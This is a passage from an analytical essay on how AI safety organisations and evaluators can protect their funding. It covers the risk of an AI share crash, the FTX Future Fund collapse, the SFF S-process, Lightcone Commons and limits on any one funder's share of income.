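That works for one kind of crash, but AI shares could also fall because a price war wiped out the companies' profits while even more people used their models, or because a serious accident frightened investors. Pollard cites high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at the chip maker Nvidia as reasons to be unsure how much money will reach charities. Internet use kept growing while the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. After a similar crash in AI shares, evaluators would still have to test the models people were using.

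A crash might not leave the field poorer than it is now, however, because the sums are so large. After an 80% fall in Anthropic's share price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, roughly twelve times what Manifund expects all the funders on its list to give in 2026. We don't know how much of the pledge would go to AI safety, and at least one founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children.

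The greater danger is that organisations expand to match peak funding. Suppose 5% of the $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, or $560 million a year. If the shares then fell by 80%, the field would receive $112 million a year from this source. That would still help an organisation that had never counted on the money, but it would be disastrous for one that had hired staff expecting the $560 million to continue.

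Having donors from rival companies gives an organisation some protection. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation would have less to give and Anthropic's founders would have more. But this gives an evaluator little protection if investors turn against the whole industry.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety organisations have already suddenly lost a major funder. In February 2022 the charitable foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund. It aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term problems. By September it had committed about $160 million.

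In November FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money and found that the exchange couldn't pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grant commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people had left jobs or started projects expecting grants that never arrived.

Organisations that had already received their money could still lose it, because American bankruptcy law can allow administrators to recover gifts made in the two years before a collapse. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The administrators also sought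 information about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

A funder's share of income can understate how much an organisation could lose. If FTX had provided 20% of a group's annual budget, the group could have lost that funding for the next year and also had to repay the current year's, a total of 40% of a year's budget.

Other funders filled part of the gap left by FTX. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply for support, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered a faster route to small grants. But Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new commitments to work on long-term risks while it reassessed, and afterwards it set a higher standard for grants. It had less to give because shares in Meta, the source of most of its donors' wealth, had lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Bitcoin fell by about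 as much. A group that relied on both FTX and Open Philanthropy could therefore lose support from both at once, even though their money came from different industries.

The comparison between FTX and Anthropic has limits, because FTX collapsed because of fraud and Anthropic is a listed company that has to publish audited accounts. But a pledge of shares isn't cash, and an organisation that signs a five-year lease because of a pledge is taking the same sort of risk as the Future Fund's grantees did. The head of one animal welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

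### Many donors or many decision-makers

A fund that pools money from many donors protects its grantees if one of those donors leaves, but the grantees still depend on the fund's managers, so for stability the fund counts as one funder. A grantee that falls out of favour with the Astralis Foundation, for instance, could lose the money of all the foundation's donors at once.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done the opposite, by dividing one donor's money among many judges. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of its 2025 round. Twelve "recommenders" took part, six on a main track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The S-process, short for "simulation process", works roughly like this:

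1. Tallinn chooses recommenders with a range of views.
2. The recommenders declare their conflicts of interest. They can't direct money to an organisation if they have a conflict.
3. For each applicant they evaluate, they draw a curve that shows how much good each extra dollar would do. The curve slopes down, because the first $100,000 usually does more good than the tenth.
4. They meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
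5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
6. Software allocates each recommender's money in small steps, always to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. Tallinn can then adjust the results.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender several times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core of the process hasn't changed since 2021, apart from a new preliminary round.

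Under these rules, an applicant needs only one enthusiastic supporter. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, received a recommendation of $1.6 million. The three recommenders on the freedom track accounted for 97% of that amount, and those on the fairness track recommended nothing. A committee deciding by majority vote might have turned MIRI down. The main track's small contribution is harder to interpret because two of its six recommenders were MIRI leaders, whom the conflict rule would have excluded from the decision.

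The S-process makes a grantee less vulnerable to one person's change of mind, but it does not protect against a fall in Tallinn's wealth, which would leave all twelve recommenders with less to give. The recommenders may also make similar mistakes, since many people in this small field know one another and have read the same arguments. The correlation formula applies to judgement as well as money, so twelve recommenders who think alike provide little more stability than one.

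Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a newer platform meant to have both several donors and several judges. Donors rank the projects they want to fund, or the evaluators whose choices they trust, and nobody can veto another donor's grant. When two donors want to support the same project, the software splits the cost. Suppose a donor with a budget of $8 million would give a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $2 million would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger donor pays $80,000 and the smaller one $20,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone.

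This helps popular projects when a donor drops out. If the larger donor left before the round closed, the software would assign the full $150,000 to the smaller donor, and projects lower on that donor's list would lose funding instead. But total funding would still shrink, and the platform began with much the same donors as everyone else. For the first round, Habryka expected $10 million from Tallinn, provided others gave $10 million, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz.

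### What extra funders cost

Every funder takes up staff time with proposals, meetings and reports. If each one requires six weeks of work a year, five funders would take up 30 weeks, which costs about $170,000 at GovAI's cost per post. That is less than 2% of a $10 million budget but 17% of a $1 million budget, so a small group has much more reason to settle for one or two funders.

Funders can also want incompatible things. A government might want an evaluator to keep a finding secret for security reasons when a foundation has paid for a public report. Nonprofit Quarterly leaves open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one, though an organisation with several can more easily refuse one of them. New money can also discourage other donors if they decide that the organisation no longer needs their help. Someone with $5,000 to give might reasonably pass over an institute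 that has just announced a $160 million grant.

Funders could reduce some of these costs by accepting the same application and the same annual report. Lightcone Commons does part of this by importing applications that groups have already sent to other funders. It charges donors 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators. The fee is probably cheaper than having each donor investigate the same project, but it adds $50,000 to the cost of a $1 million grant.

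### A ceiling on each funder's share

Unequal shares reduce the benefit of having several funders. Suppose an organisation has five independent funders, and each one's giving has a standard deviation of 40%. If one funder provides 80% of the organisation's income and the others 5% each, total income has a standard deviation of 32%. If the largest provides 40% and the others 15% each, the standard deviation is 20%, close to the 18% for equal shares. An organisation can therefore get most of the benefit by keeping its largest funder to 40% of income, without turning away money to make the shares equal.

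Some advisers recommend a stricter limit. The accounting firm WUCPAs writes in *Build a More Resilient Nonprofit with Revenue Diversification* that healthy nonprofits generally get no more than 25% to 30% of their revenue from any one stream. It offers no evidence for the figure, and a "stream" may include many donors.

AI safety organisations couldn't all limit each funder to 30% of their income, because one funder has too much of the money. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to provide $1 billion in 2026 and the other funders on its list to provide $852 million. Under a 30% limit, that $852 million would have to make up at least 70% of the total, so Coefficient could give only $365 million, leaving $635 million unspent. Government money and fees would raise the amount Coefficient could give somewhat, but a strict limit across the field would still prevent far more research than it protected.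 A limit makes more sense for evaluators, whose findings a funder might want to change, than for an institute that works on the mathematics of alignment.

A large funder can instead help its grantees find other funders. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which pay out only when a grantee raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about 28% of the money the fund recommended that year, including $428,000 of the $548,000 recommended for METR. Applicants who accepted this condition got a boost in the evaluation. But a group that fails to find other donors also loses the matching money, so these pledges suit established organisations better than new ones.

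Capping each donor separately has the same weakness as capping each client separately if the donors' wealth is all in AI shares. An evaluator could copy FAR.AI's combined cap on developers' money by setting one cap, of perhaps half its income, for all such donors, and look to governments and older foundations for the rest. If the two halves were uncorrelated and each had a standard deviation of 40%, its total income would have a standard deviation of 28%, which is lower than it could get from AI donors with a correlation of 0.8, however many it had.
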